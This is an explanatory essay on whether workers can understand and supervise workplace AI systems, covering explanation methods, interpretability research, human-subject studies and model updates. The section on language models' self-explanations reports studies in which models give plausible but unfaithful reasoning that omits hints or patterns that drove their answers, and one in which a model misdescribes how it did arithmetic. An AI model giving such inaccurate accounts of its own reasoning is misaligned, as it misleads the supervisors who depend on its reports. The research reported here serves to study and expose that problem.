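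The inequality could matter more for a system that writes long reports, although even there it cannot mean that the explanation of a single response must be much longer than the response. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they see little hope of calculating the complexity of a real environment. They hypothesize that no short program could do what large language models do, and find this plausible because text generation worked poorly before such models existed. Their result applies to any kind of explanation, including explanations of a model's internal states. But for the planner, Rudin's and Rao's simpler argument is more relevant.

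### Models that people can read

If complexity makes an explanation impossible, an employer can look for a simpler model. Yampolskiy considers a related option, a system that makes only decisions it can explain, but objects that it would sometimes have to pass over the best decision. Bérastégui also mentions a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She argues that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table.

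One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The team could then correct these and try again, so interpretability made the predictions *more* accurate.

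Rudin's best-known example is a replacement for COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information about a person. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and found a list of rules short enough to fit in a sentence. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everybody else. Its rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the county's data were similar to those of COMPAS. This doesn't make either model accurate or fair, but a judge could learn the short one by heart and see at once that it ignores how serious the present charge is. She suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS ignores it too.

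A supervisor of such a model can have complete predictive understanding and most of the mechanistic understanding as well. She would still not know why men of 20 and men of 21 should differ, because the rules explain how the model makes its predictions but not what causes the difference. Interpretable models also take more effort to build, and many organisations have nobody who knows how to build them.

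Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. She had worked mainly in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data fits in tables. She acknowledges that neural networks have greatly improved computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into them too. Nobody has yet found a short list of rules that can draft a letter or summarise a meeting. But a warehouse's order records are the kind of data on which she expects simple models to do well, so the planner's employer should at least ask the vendor how an interpretable model would have performed.

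### Explanations of a single decision

Most explanation methods describe one decision, or the model's behaviour for inputs close to a given one, rather than the whole model. Such a local explanation only has to be accurate for nearby inputs. Rao shows that local explanation is no harder than explaining the whole model and may be much easier: with explanations of the same complexity, the average error of the best local explanations is never greater than the worst error of the best explanation for all inputs.

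Yampolskiy doubts that even a single decision by an AI system can be explained both briefly and accurately. In his example, a lender's neural network uses a hundred facts about a loan applicant. A list of all hundred facts, with the network's weights, would not be very useful. An explanation that gives only the one or two most important facts is inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

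Only some decisions can be explained both briefly and accurately. Suppose a lender uses a simple system that adds up points for a hundred facts and approves anyone with a total of zero or more. One applicant gets −60 points for having no income and −20 for a recent bankruptcy, and all the other facts together could add at most 50. The total cannot rise above −30, so these two facts guarantee a refusal, and an explanation that gives only them is entirely accurate. If another applicant misses the threshold by one point after a hundred small additions and subtractions, no short list of facts is enough to guarantee the refusal.

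### Shapley values

Feature attribution, a popular way to explain single decisions, gives each input a number for its share in the output. Many tools calculate these shares with a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among players. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in a method called SHAP.

The method compares the actual input with a baseline, for example an order in which every feature is zero. It switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages these changes over every possible order of switching. With n features, the share of feature i is

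φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all groups S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values.

Suppose that x₁ is 1 if an order contains frozen goods, x₂ is 1 if the customer has paid for fast delivery, and the output is the order's priority. Here are two invented systems that assign it:

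| x₁ (frozen) | x₂ (fast delivery) | f = x₁ × x₂ | g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The planner asks why a frozen order with fast delivery got a priority of 1. The baseline is (0, 0). In system f, switching x₁ first changes nothing, and switching x₂ then raises the output from 0 to 1. If x₂ is switched first, the whole increase comes from switching x₁. Averaged over the two sequences, each feature contributes one half. In system g, each switch adds one half in either sequence, so each feature's average contribution is also one half.

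The two systems gave this order the same priority, and both explanations are "half because it is frozen, half because of fast delivery". But if the customer had ordered nothing frozen, x₁ would be 0, and the priority would be 0 in system f and 0.5 in system g. Subtracting the half attributed to frozen goods gives 0.5, which is right for g but wrong for f. The planner cannot tell from the attributions which system she has, even though they were calculated correctly.

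### The impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, as one half and one half add up to 1 here. A method that is complete in this technical sense need not give a complete explanation. A method is *linear* if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

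The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, which neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, a person who uses the attributions to infer how the model behaves can do no better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this result to several practical tasks, including describing how the model responds to small changes in the input, checking whether it relies on an irrelevant feature, and telling people what to change to get a different decision. Roughly, a flexible model can behave one way near the actual input and quite differently along the path from the baseline, and a single number for each feature mixes the two.

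"Can do no better" describes what is possible, not what usually happens. The attributions may be informative for many actual models, but the person reading them can't be sure of this unless she knows something more about the model. If the vendor tells the planner that her system is a weighted sum, for example, she can rule out f and work out from the two halves exactly what the system does with all four kinds of order.

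*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), by Eric Günther and colleagues, counts an explanation as informative if it narrows down which models could have produced it. By this standard, several popular methods are uninformative when the range of possible models is wide. SHAP is uninformative even if one knows that the model is a decision tree. The paper also gives conditions under which such methods become informative, which depend on what one knows about the model beforehand.

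Another response is to report how features act together. For the two priority systems, one can add the outputs for (1, 1) and (0, 0), then subtract the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The result is 1 for system f and 0 for system g, which tells them apart. But with 20 features, there are 1,048,555 groups of two or more that might act together, and a full list would have the same compression problem.

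Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. They show that this can outperform many complex attribution methods. The planner could enter a test order with fast delivery and nothing frozen, and she could tell from a single result whether she has f or g. She would need a way to run such tests without sending real parcels to the wrong place. That is much easier to ask of a vendor than a complete explanation.

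### Fidelity to the outputs and fidelity to the workings

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which built a simpler model to approximate COMPAS. That model included race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. She prefers to call such approximations "summaries of predictions". Her point is about how COMPAS works, not whether its results are fair, since a tool that doesn't use race can still treat racial groups very differently.

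The planner's rule that frozen goods go to station 3 was right nine times out of ten. Rudin warns that people cannot trust an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, because it is wrong the other 10%. That seems too strict, since a planner who knew that her rule failed only for bulky orders could still rely on it for all the others. But an average of 90% does not show where the errors are, and they may be in exactly the cases where a supervisor should intervene.

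Some explanations omit so much that they fit any answer. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. Rudin shows two essentially identical maps for the same picture of a dog, one as evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it shows a transverse flute. People who see only the map for the correct answer may conclude that the network recognises dogs the way they do, when they have learned only which part of the picture influenced its answer.

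### Language models' explanations of themselves

A worker can ask a language model why it gave an answer and will get a fluent reply, which is also an output of the model. Training makes the model likely to produce the kinds of reasons people give, but does not ensure that those reasons describe the calculation behind the answer.

Researchers test a model's explanation of its answer by changing a detail in the input that should not matter. If the answer changes, that detail must have influenced it, and an honest explanation should include it. Suppose a planner uses a language model to assign orders to stations, and the model explains that one order went to station 3 because it contained frozen goods. She enters the order again, changing only the supplier's name. If the order now goes to station 5 and the model still gives the frozen goods as its reason, its explanation has left out the effect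 of the supplier's name.

In one such test, from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models several multiple-choice questions as examples, with the options arranged so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. In their written reasoning, they gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

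Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These chains can leave out information that influenced the answer, though they might be expected to reflect the actual calculation better than an explanation given afterwards. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. With further training that rewarded correct answers, the rate rose at first but soon levelled off.

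The test detects one kind of omission, so these percentages do not mean that three-quarters of everything in the reasoning was false. It also used questions that a model could answer without much reasoning, and a model that has to work through a difficult problem in writing may depend more on what it writes. Both companies have since released several newer models, whose rates may be quite different. Still, the experiments show that a worker cannot assume that even a detailed self-explanation contains the decisive reason.

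A model's explanations of itself do have some connection to what happens inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Since the concept did not appear in the text, the model could only have got it from its internal state. The result is scientifically interesting, but the success rate is too low for a supervisor to rely on such reports.

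### Reading a model's internals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a model as it runs and try to identify the steps of the calculation, rather than relying on what the model writes about itself. The CDC calls this kind of insight a highly sought-after goal for society and the workplace, and hopes it might one day turn incomprehensible systems into machines whose safety people can understand.

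The agency refers to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic examined the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A single unit in such a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers trained a second network to represent the model's activity as a combination of millions of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. People could understand many of these features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it appeared in English, in other languages or in a picture. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature influences the output.

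In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how such features affect one another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the approximate size of the sum, another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. In this case the researchers could compare the model's explanation directly with its calculation, and they found that the explanation was wrong although the answer was correct.

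Progress of this kind suggests that people can learn something about the steps between input and output, but it has not produced a complete explanation. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what happened. The features also reproduce the model's activity only approximately, and a person can't take in a list of millions of features any better than a list of weights.

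Researchers can still answer particular questions without completing the list. If they found separate features for the temperature code and the supplier's name in the planner's system, they could switch off each in turn and see which one changed the packing station. The planner could not run this test herself and would need to trust whoever did, but they could explain the result to her in one sentence.

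### The comparison with human decisions

Human decisions do not have complete explanations either. Yampolskiy points out that most people cannot say how they recognise a face or what attracts them to someone. He also cites experiments in which split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, readily make up reasons for their actions afterwards. He takes this as evidence that every sufficiently complex intelligence is partly unexplainable. The same facts suggest an objection to the critics of AI oversight. If employers trust people who cannot fully explain themselves, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

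The objection is a good argument against the claim that supervision requires a complete explanation. The planner also supervises the pickers, and she doesn't need an explanation of their brain activity to do it.

A supervisor knows a great deal about people from being one and living among them. She can guess that a warehouse picker will be slower at the end of a shift and may mix up two similar boxes, and she has some idea of which excuses to believe. She has no comparable experience of neural networks, which can make mistakes that no person would. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and nothing about the patient's body. A hospital manager who judged this network as she would a radiologist would not think to check for that. A supervisor's understanding of her staff is therefore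 no reason to assume that she understands her AI system equally well. This lack of experience also makes partial explanations more valuable, since Rudin thinks that even an imperfect one would have exposed the problem with the X-rays.

### Which kinds of understanding are out of reach

The compression argument applies most directly to predictive understanding. If a model has no description short enough for people to take in, nobody can know what it will do with every possible input. Complete mechanistic understanding is then impossible too, because a person who grasped every step of the calculation could predict every output. Operating knowledge doesn't require any description of the model, so the planner can still learn that the system performs badly after a stocktake and how to stop it safely.

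The argument also sets no limit on how good an incomplete understanding can be. The planner could still predict 99% of the allocations and know the few facts about the mechanism that matter most in her work. For example, there may well be a short, true answer to whether frozen goods go to station 3 because of the temperature code or because of the supplier's name. If nobody has told her the answer, it is more likely that the vendor has not looked for it than that a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity rules it out.

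## What workers take from the explanations they are given

Suppose a researcher finds that the planner's system chooses station 3 because of the supplier's name, and the vendor adds this explanation to the planner's screen. The planner still has to read it, interpret it correctly, remember it and apply it to the next order. She may ignore it because the queue is growing, or take it to mean that the supplier has asked for station 3. She may also understand it but forget it before the second supplier's frozen goods arrive three weeks later.

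### Measuring what people have understood

The most direct test is to ask people to predict what the model will do with a new case. Researchers call this forward simulation, and it is much like the test Sheridan and Hennessy suggested for operators. People who have not read, interpreted or remembered the explanation will usually do badly at it.

Another test measures whether people correct a large mistake made by the model. This is closer to a supervisor's work, but the result also depends on what people know about the task. They can spot a mistake without understanding the model, and they can correctly predict its answer without realising that the answer is wrong.

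Many studies ask people to rate how well they understand the system. These ratings are easy to collect, but they measure how well people feel they understand it, and someone who has just read a clear explanation has not yet had a chance to find out what she cannot do with it.

Researchers also measure how accurate people's decisions are when they have the AI's advice. Their accuracy matters to an employer, but it is weak evidence of understanding, because people can become more accurate just by accepting more advice from a good system.

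### Seeing the whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the kind of simple model that Rudin recommends. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of facts about each apartment. Some participants had a version that used two facts, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others had a version that used eight. About half could see the weights, while the rest saw only the predicted price. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in what people did came from how the model looked on the screen.

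Participants in the first experiment guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, and those who could see all the weights of the eight-feature model guessed worst. The eight weights were a complete and correct explanation of the model, but seeing them made participants worse at predicting its output than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but their second experiment gave the same result.

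Better predictions did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although they would have made better estimates by copying either model. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. Participants who could see this weight corrected the inflated price less than those who could not.

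Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In their fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. Seeing the weights still gave people no clear advantage. The participants were laypeople, and an estate agent might have noticed the third bathroom without a note. But the experiments show that people can become better at predicting a model's output without becoming better at catching its mistakes, which supervisors need to do.

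### Explanations of wrong answers

Earlier studies had often found that explanations make people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people, who would have done even better by copying it. They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted passages in the review or a short written argument.

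On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the reviews, it made no significant difference whether an expert or a program had chosen the highlighted text.

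The small change in the average combines two larger, opposite changes. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In one example, the AI wrongly judged a book review to be positive, and the display highlighted the most positive sentence in it. That sentence did support the AI's answer, so an accurate explanation of why a system made a mistake can look like an argument for the mistake. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the best evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. This seemed to make people agree with the AI less in those cases, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

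The book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate on the reviews that the AI got wrong. Most people could recognise these mistakes without help, and the researchers suggest that participants noticed them and learned to rely on the AI less.

### Overrated understanding

People often believe they understand a device until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read SHAP explanations. A model estimated the risk that borrowers would miss a repayment. Participants explored a table of loan requests in which colours showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the estimated risk. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online.

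Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 several times. A rating of 4 meant that they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and 7 that they also knew the effect of particular values and how these might interact. The average ratings were:

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
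| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On the test, participants with a moderator answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, and those online answered 2.66. Six questions had five possible answers and two had three, so guessing would give an average of about 1.9 correct answers (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The explanations may have taught people something, but not much. Online participants still felt that they understood the model better after seeing the explanations. Their ratings of their own understanding did not fall when they took the test, only when they saw their results, and the final average was lower than before they had seen any explanations.

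Unsurprisingly, people in the experiment lowered their ratings after learning that they had failed most of a test, but it is less clear how wrong their original ratings were. The test may have been too hard for someone who deserved a 4, since knowing which features matter most is not enough to say whether a borrower's risk is 30% or 70%.

In a more recent study, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ratings with performance under tighter control. They had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes. Highlighting on each graph was meant to show which part the AI had used. The graphs were artificial, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The researchers had designed the AI, so they could also control how accurate the highlighting was. It covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region, depending on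 the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs, seeing the AI's actual answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without this feedback.

Participants predicted the AI less accurately when the explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The correctness of explanations therefore matters to the people reading them, but not every improvement does. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted the AI well. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, rather than making everyone's predictions slightly worse.

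Some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, just as the planner might attribute to the temperature code an effect that comes from the supplier's name. People's ratings of their own understanding also matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. Both findings come from exploratory analyses and need confirmation. Supervisors usually cannot check whether an explanation is correct, so if the second finding holds up, they also cannot tell whether their own feeling of understanding is reliable.

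### The product allocators

Participants in experiments like these have little at stake. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) examines allocators at a large fashion company, the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. They received recommendations from an algorithm but could overrule them. The study combined a field experiment with 31 interviews of 14 employees, ten of them allocators.

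The company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown's article from the MIT Sloan business school, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. Half of the decisions came with advice from an interpretable algorithm, a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. The other half came with advice from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data and accounted for factors such as promotions and holidays. Allocators could not easily follow how this model reached its recommendations.

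When the allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque algorithm than from the interpretable one, which let them see where its advice came from. They also achieved better results with the opaque algorithm, although the two performed about equally well. When allocators overruled the interpretable algorithm, stores ran out of stock more often, and sales and revenue were lower.

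For example, suppose a store has sold 4, 6 and 11 handbags in the last three weeks, and the algorithm weights these weeks 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It recommends sending 8 bags (0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 11 = 8.1). The allocator was thinking of sending 5. She looks at the formula, sees that last week's 11 accounts for most of the result, and decides that good weather caused those sales. She sends 5 bags, and the store sells out by Thursday.

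In the interviews, DeStefano and colleagues found that allocators often made up stories of this kind to connect the inputs with a surprising recommendation, and then overruled it. The researchers call this *overconfident troubleshooting*, in which people reject advice because they believe they understand the inner workings of a complex process better than they do. The allocators could not do this with the opaque model because they could not see how it worked.

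The allocator in the example understands exactly how the formula turned past sales into a recommendation. This makes her wrongly confident that she also knows why customers bought the bags, which the formula does not explain. Her feeling of understanding and her understanding of the formula may both be genuine and still be a poor guide to when she should intervene. The published accounts report no test of how well allocators could predict either algorithm's recommendations, so the study is better evidence about the effects of feeling that one understands than about how much of that feeling was mistaken.

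The allocators also had reason to trust the opaque model because they knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to this knowledge combined with the model's opacity, so opacity alone might have had a smaller effect or none.

Accepting the opaque model's advice worked well because the advice was good. If the model had developed a serious fault, the same allocators might well have accepted its bad advice too, and supervisors are there largely to catch such faults. This result is therefore not a reason for employers to keep supervisors ignorant of how a system works.

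### Explanations with and without feedback

Supervisors might use explanations better if they could find out afterwards whether their decisions had been right. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, and that explanations did not change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). In a typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session, had no practice, and were not told the correct answers. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any such feedback.

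When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval: 0.11 to 0.48 worse). When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, but the interval runs from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better, so the true effect could be zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

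That is plausible, but these studies cannot establish it. None of them compared people who received feedback with people who did not, and only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, while 148 came from conditions with explanations alone. Good results in such a study also need not be due to the explanations. In the experiment on reviews and logic questions, participants learned after every review whether they had been right. Working with the AI, they did better than either people or the AI alone, but they did equally well when the AI gave no explanation.

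Another experiment, *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, found that feedback on outcomes affected people's trust in an AI more reliably than interpretability did. This suggests that people pay more attention to whether a system is right than to how it works, although trust is not the same as understanding. Many supervisors get little feedback on outcomes, or get it too late to connect it with a particular decision.

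### The transparency fallacy

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned against what they called a "transparency fallacy". They argued that a legal right to an explanation would often do little to protect people affected by automated decisions, such as loan applicants, because most people lack the time, resources and expertise to use one. Privacy notices have the same weakness, since people formally agree to them but hardly anyone can read them all or negotiate their terms.

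The argument applies to workers with some changes. Suppose the planner's system attaches an explanation to each order, and she needs 20 seconds to read one. She would need 20 minutes for a batch of 60 orders, but the batch leaves in five minutes. Even if she finds the time, she may misread the numbers, as most of the participants in Chromik and colleagues' study probably did. If she correctly works out that the system is responding to the supplier's name, she can stop it or move the orders by hand, but she cannot change the model, and her managers may tell her to leave the system running.

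Bérastégui made much the same forecast about workers. The experiments give it some support, though they mostly concern expertise. Participants had nothing to do but look at the explanations, so they probably learned more than a busy worker would.

A supervisor is still better placed to learn from explanations than a loan applicant, who receives one and may never deal with the system again. The planner sees hundreds from the same system and can learn to recognise the strange ones. An explanation can also help workers who never read it, if a union, a safety representative or an outside expert can examine it for them. One person who discovers the problem with the supplier's name can get it fixed for every warehouse that uses the system. It is a fallacy to assume that workers understand a system because an explanation is available, but that is no reason to withhold explanations.

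### When explanations help

Explanations have improved people's performance in several studies, though not always in a way that helps with supervision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments and found that in one, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people recognise deceptive texts. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and the explanations contained little information they did not already have. Most people can recognise a negative review without a highlighted sentence, but they are very bad at spotting a fake one.

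In one of the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues list, people who looked for fake reviews on their own were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as chance. With an AI and its explanations they were right 74.6% of the time, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. They benefited mostly by relying on the AI's judgment, and letting them overrule such a system would reduce accuracy.

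An explanation is more useful to a supervisor if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues studied this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), using mazes and a simulated AI that suggested the exit. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the display also showed the AI's route, because they could see where it went through a wall. In easy mazes the route made little difference, since people could find the exit themselves. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but they do not let a supervisor check in this way whether it was right.

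The apartment experiments fit this account. People were better at predicting a two-feature model when they could see its workings, probably because they could do the sum. The disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared when people were given a note about the apartment's unusual rooms, rather than about the model. In a 2025 experiment, Tobias Rieger and colleagues similarly found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved the joint performance of people and AI in controlling a changing process. Vendors can often provide this kind of operating knowledge without revealing the model's internal workings.

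The value of an explanation also depends on who uses it. Clancey (2019) recalled in a panel talk that the developers of MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, used its explanations every day to improve its models of diseases. They could read the program's reasoning, had time to think about it and could change anything they found wrong. He argued that designers have to fit explanations to the work, because someone who must act within seconds needs a different explanation from someone who can spend days on a plan.

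The planner could use a message that read "sent to station 5 because of the supplier; contains frozen goods; station 5 has no freezer". She could check the message by looking at the station, and move the order before it thawed. She would still need the vendor to change the model.

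## How updates make an explanation obsolete

Suppose the vendor retrains the planner's system on records that include the second supplier, and the new version chooses the packing station by the temperature code. Frozen food now goes to station 3 whichever supplier delivers it. The planner had asked for this, but her explanation, that the system chooses the station by the supplier's name, is now false.

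Changes like this are the critics' second reason for doubting that supervisors can understand AI systems. Howard (2022) writes in *Algorithms and the future of work* that the growing complexity of commercial algorithms makes them hard for designers, manufacturers and users to understand, especially if the algorithms learn and can "change their decision logic during operation". Howard was then director of the US institute for research on workplace safety. His article is a commentary and gives no figures for how many workplace systems learn this way.

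### What can change in a deployed system

A system can change in at least four ways after an employer has started using it:

- **Continuous learning.** The system adjusts its weights as new data arrive. The planner's system could learn from every order and behave differently in the afternoon than it did in the morning.
- **Scheduled retraining.** The vendor trains the model again at intervals, perhaps every quarter, on more recent records.
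- **Replacement.** The supplier puts a different model behind the same screen.
- **Changed instructions or memory.** The weights stay the same, but someone edits the standing instructions that a language model receives with every request, or gives it new documents to search. Some systems also store notes from earlier conversations and use them in later ones.

Conditions can also change while a model stays fixed, as the orders did when the second supplier started delivering frozen goods. Howard (2025), in *The Future of Work is Agentic and Robotic*, lists this separately as "concept drift", a mismatch between the conditions a developer optimised an algorithm for and those in which it operates. An accurate explanation of a fixed model stays accurate when conditions change, so one from before the second supplier arrived would still have helped the planner.

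Continuous learning, the case that most worries Howard, is probably the least common of the four. In medicine, manufacturers generally lock a model once a regulator has authorised it, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after it reaches the market. There seem to be no comparable figures for warehouses or offices. Suppliers frequently replace the language models they run on their own computers. Anthropic released five versions of its Claude Opus model between February and September 2026. Edits to instructions and documents are probably even more frequent, since an employer can make them in minutes without the supplier.

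### Why a correct account stops being correct

Retraining can change how a model works even if the new records look much like the old ones. Usually many models fit the same data about equally well, and chance details of training determine which one the vendor gets. Before the second supplier arrived, a model that used the temperature code and a model that used the supplier's name would have treated every order identically. A vendor who retrained the system in those months could have switched from one to the other without knowing it. The planner's predictions would have stayed just as good, with no visible sign that a previously correct explanation of the mechanism was now false.

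An explanation can also stay true while predictions based on it fail. If the vendor keeps the mechanism but lowers the weight at which the system treats an order as bulky, an explanation that mentions weight is still true, but the planner will mispredict some of the orders near the limit. Operating knowledge survives updates best, at least the part about the model's surroundings. For example, pressing stop leaves half-filled trolleys in the aisles whichever version is running. Knowledge of where the system fails goes out of date much more easily.

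### The compatibility of an update

Gagan Bansal and another group of colleagues proposed a way to measure how much of this knowledge survives in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Of the cases that the old version got right, they take the share that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

In an invented example, a worker and an AI system handle 100 cases. The old version gets 80 right and the new one 90:

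| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The new version is correct in 72 of the 80 cases that the old version got right, so its compatibility is 0.9. It makes half as many mistakes as the old version, but eight of its ten mistakes are in cases where the worker had learned to trust the system.

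Suppose she knew exactly where the old version failed. She accepted its answers in the 80 cases it got right and decided the other 20 herself, getting 18 right, for a total of 98. If she carries on in the same way after the update, the total falls to 90, because the new version is right in only 72 of the 80 cases she leaves to it. A colleague who knows nothing about the system and accepts every answer goes from 80 to 90, so her knowledge of the old version no longer gives her any advantage over him. If she can learn where the new version fails, she will accept its 90 correct answers and decide the other ten cases herself. At the same rate of success she gets nine of those right, for a total of 99. The update is therefore worth having in the long run, provided she has time to learn the new pattern before the next update.

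Bansal and his colleagues tested the effect of an update with an online game in which participants judged whether products on an assembly line were faulty. An AI recommended an answer, and participants could accept it or work the answer out themselves. The AI's mistakes followed a pattern in visible features such as shape and colour, so people could learn when to distrust it. Partway through, a more accurate version replaced it. Teams of a person and the AI did better if the new version's mistakes stayed within the old pattern, but worse if it made mistakes outside it, even though the new version was more accurate.

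The mistakes in the game followed a much tidier pattern than those of most real systems. Workers whose system makes less regular mistakes have probably learned less about them, so an update makes less of their knowledge obsolete, but they will also find it harder to learn a new pattern. The team also retrained ordinary models on data about re-arrests, credit risk and deaths in hospital, and found that standard methods did not produce compatible updates.

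Compatibility depends only on which answers are correct, not on the reasons for them. On the records from before the second supplier, the version that uses the supplier's name and the one that uses the temperature code have a compatibility of 1. An update can therefore make a worker's explanation of the system wrong even though everything she knows about where it fails is still true.

### Advice that expires

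A counterfactual explanation describes what would have led to a different decision, for example "you would have got the early shift if you had picked five more orders an hour". People naturally take this as advice, but acting on it may take months, and by then the employer may be using a new model.

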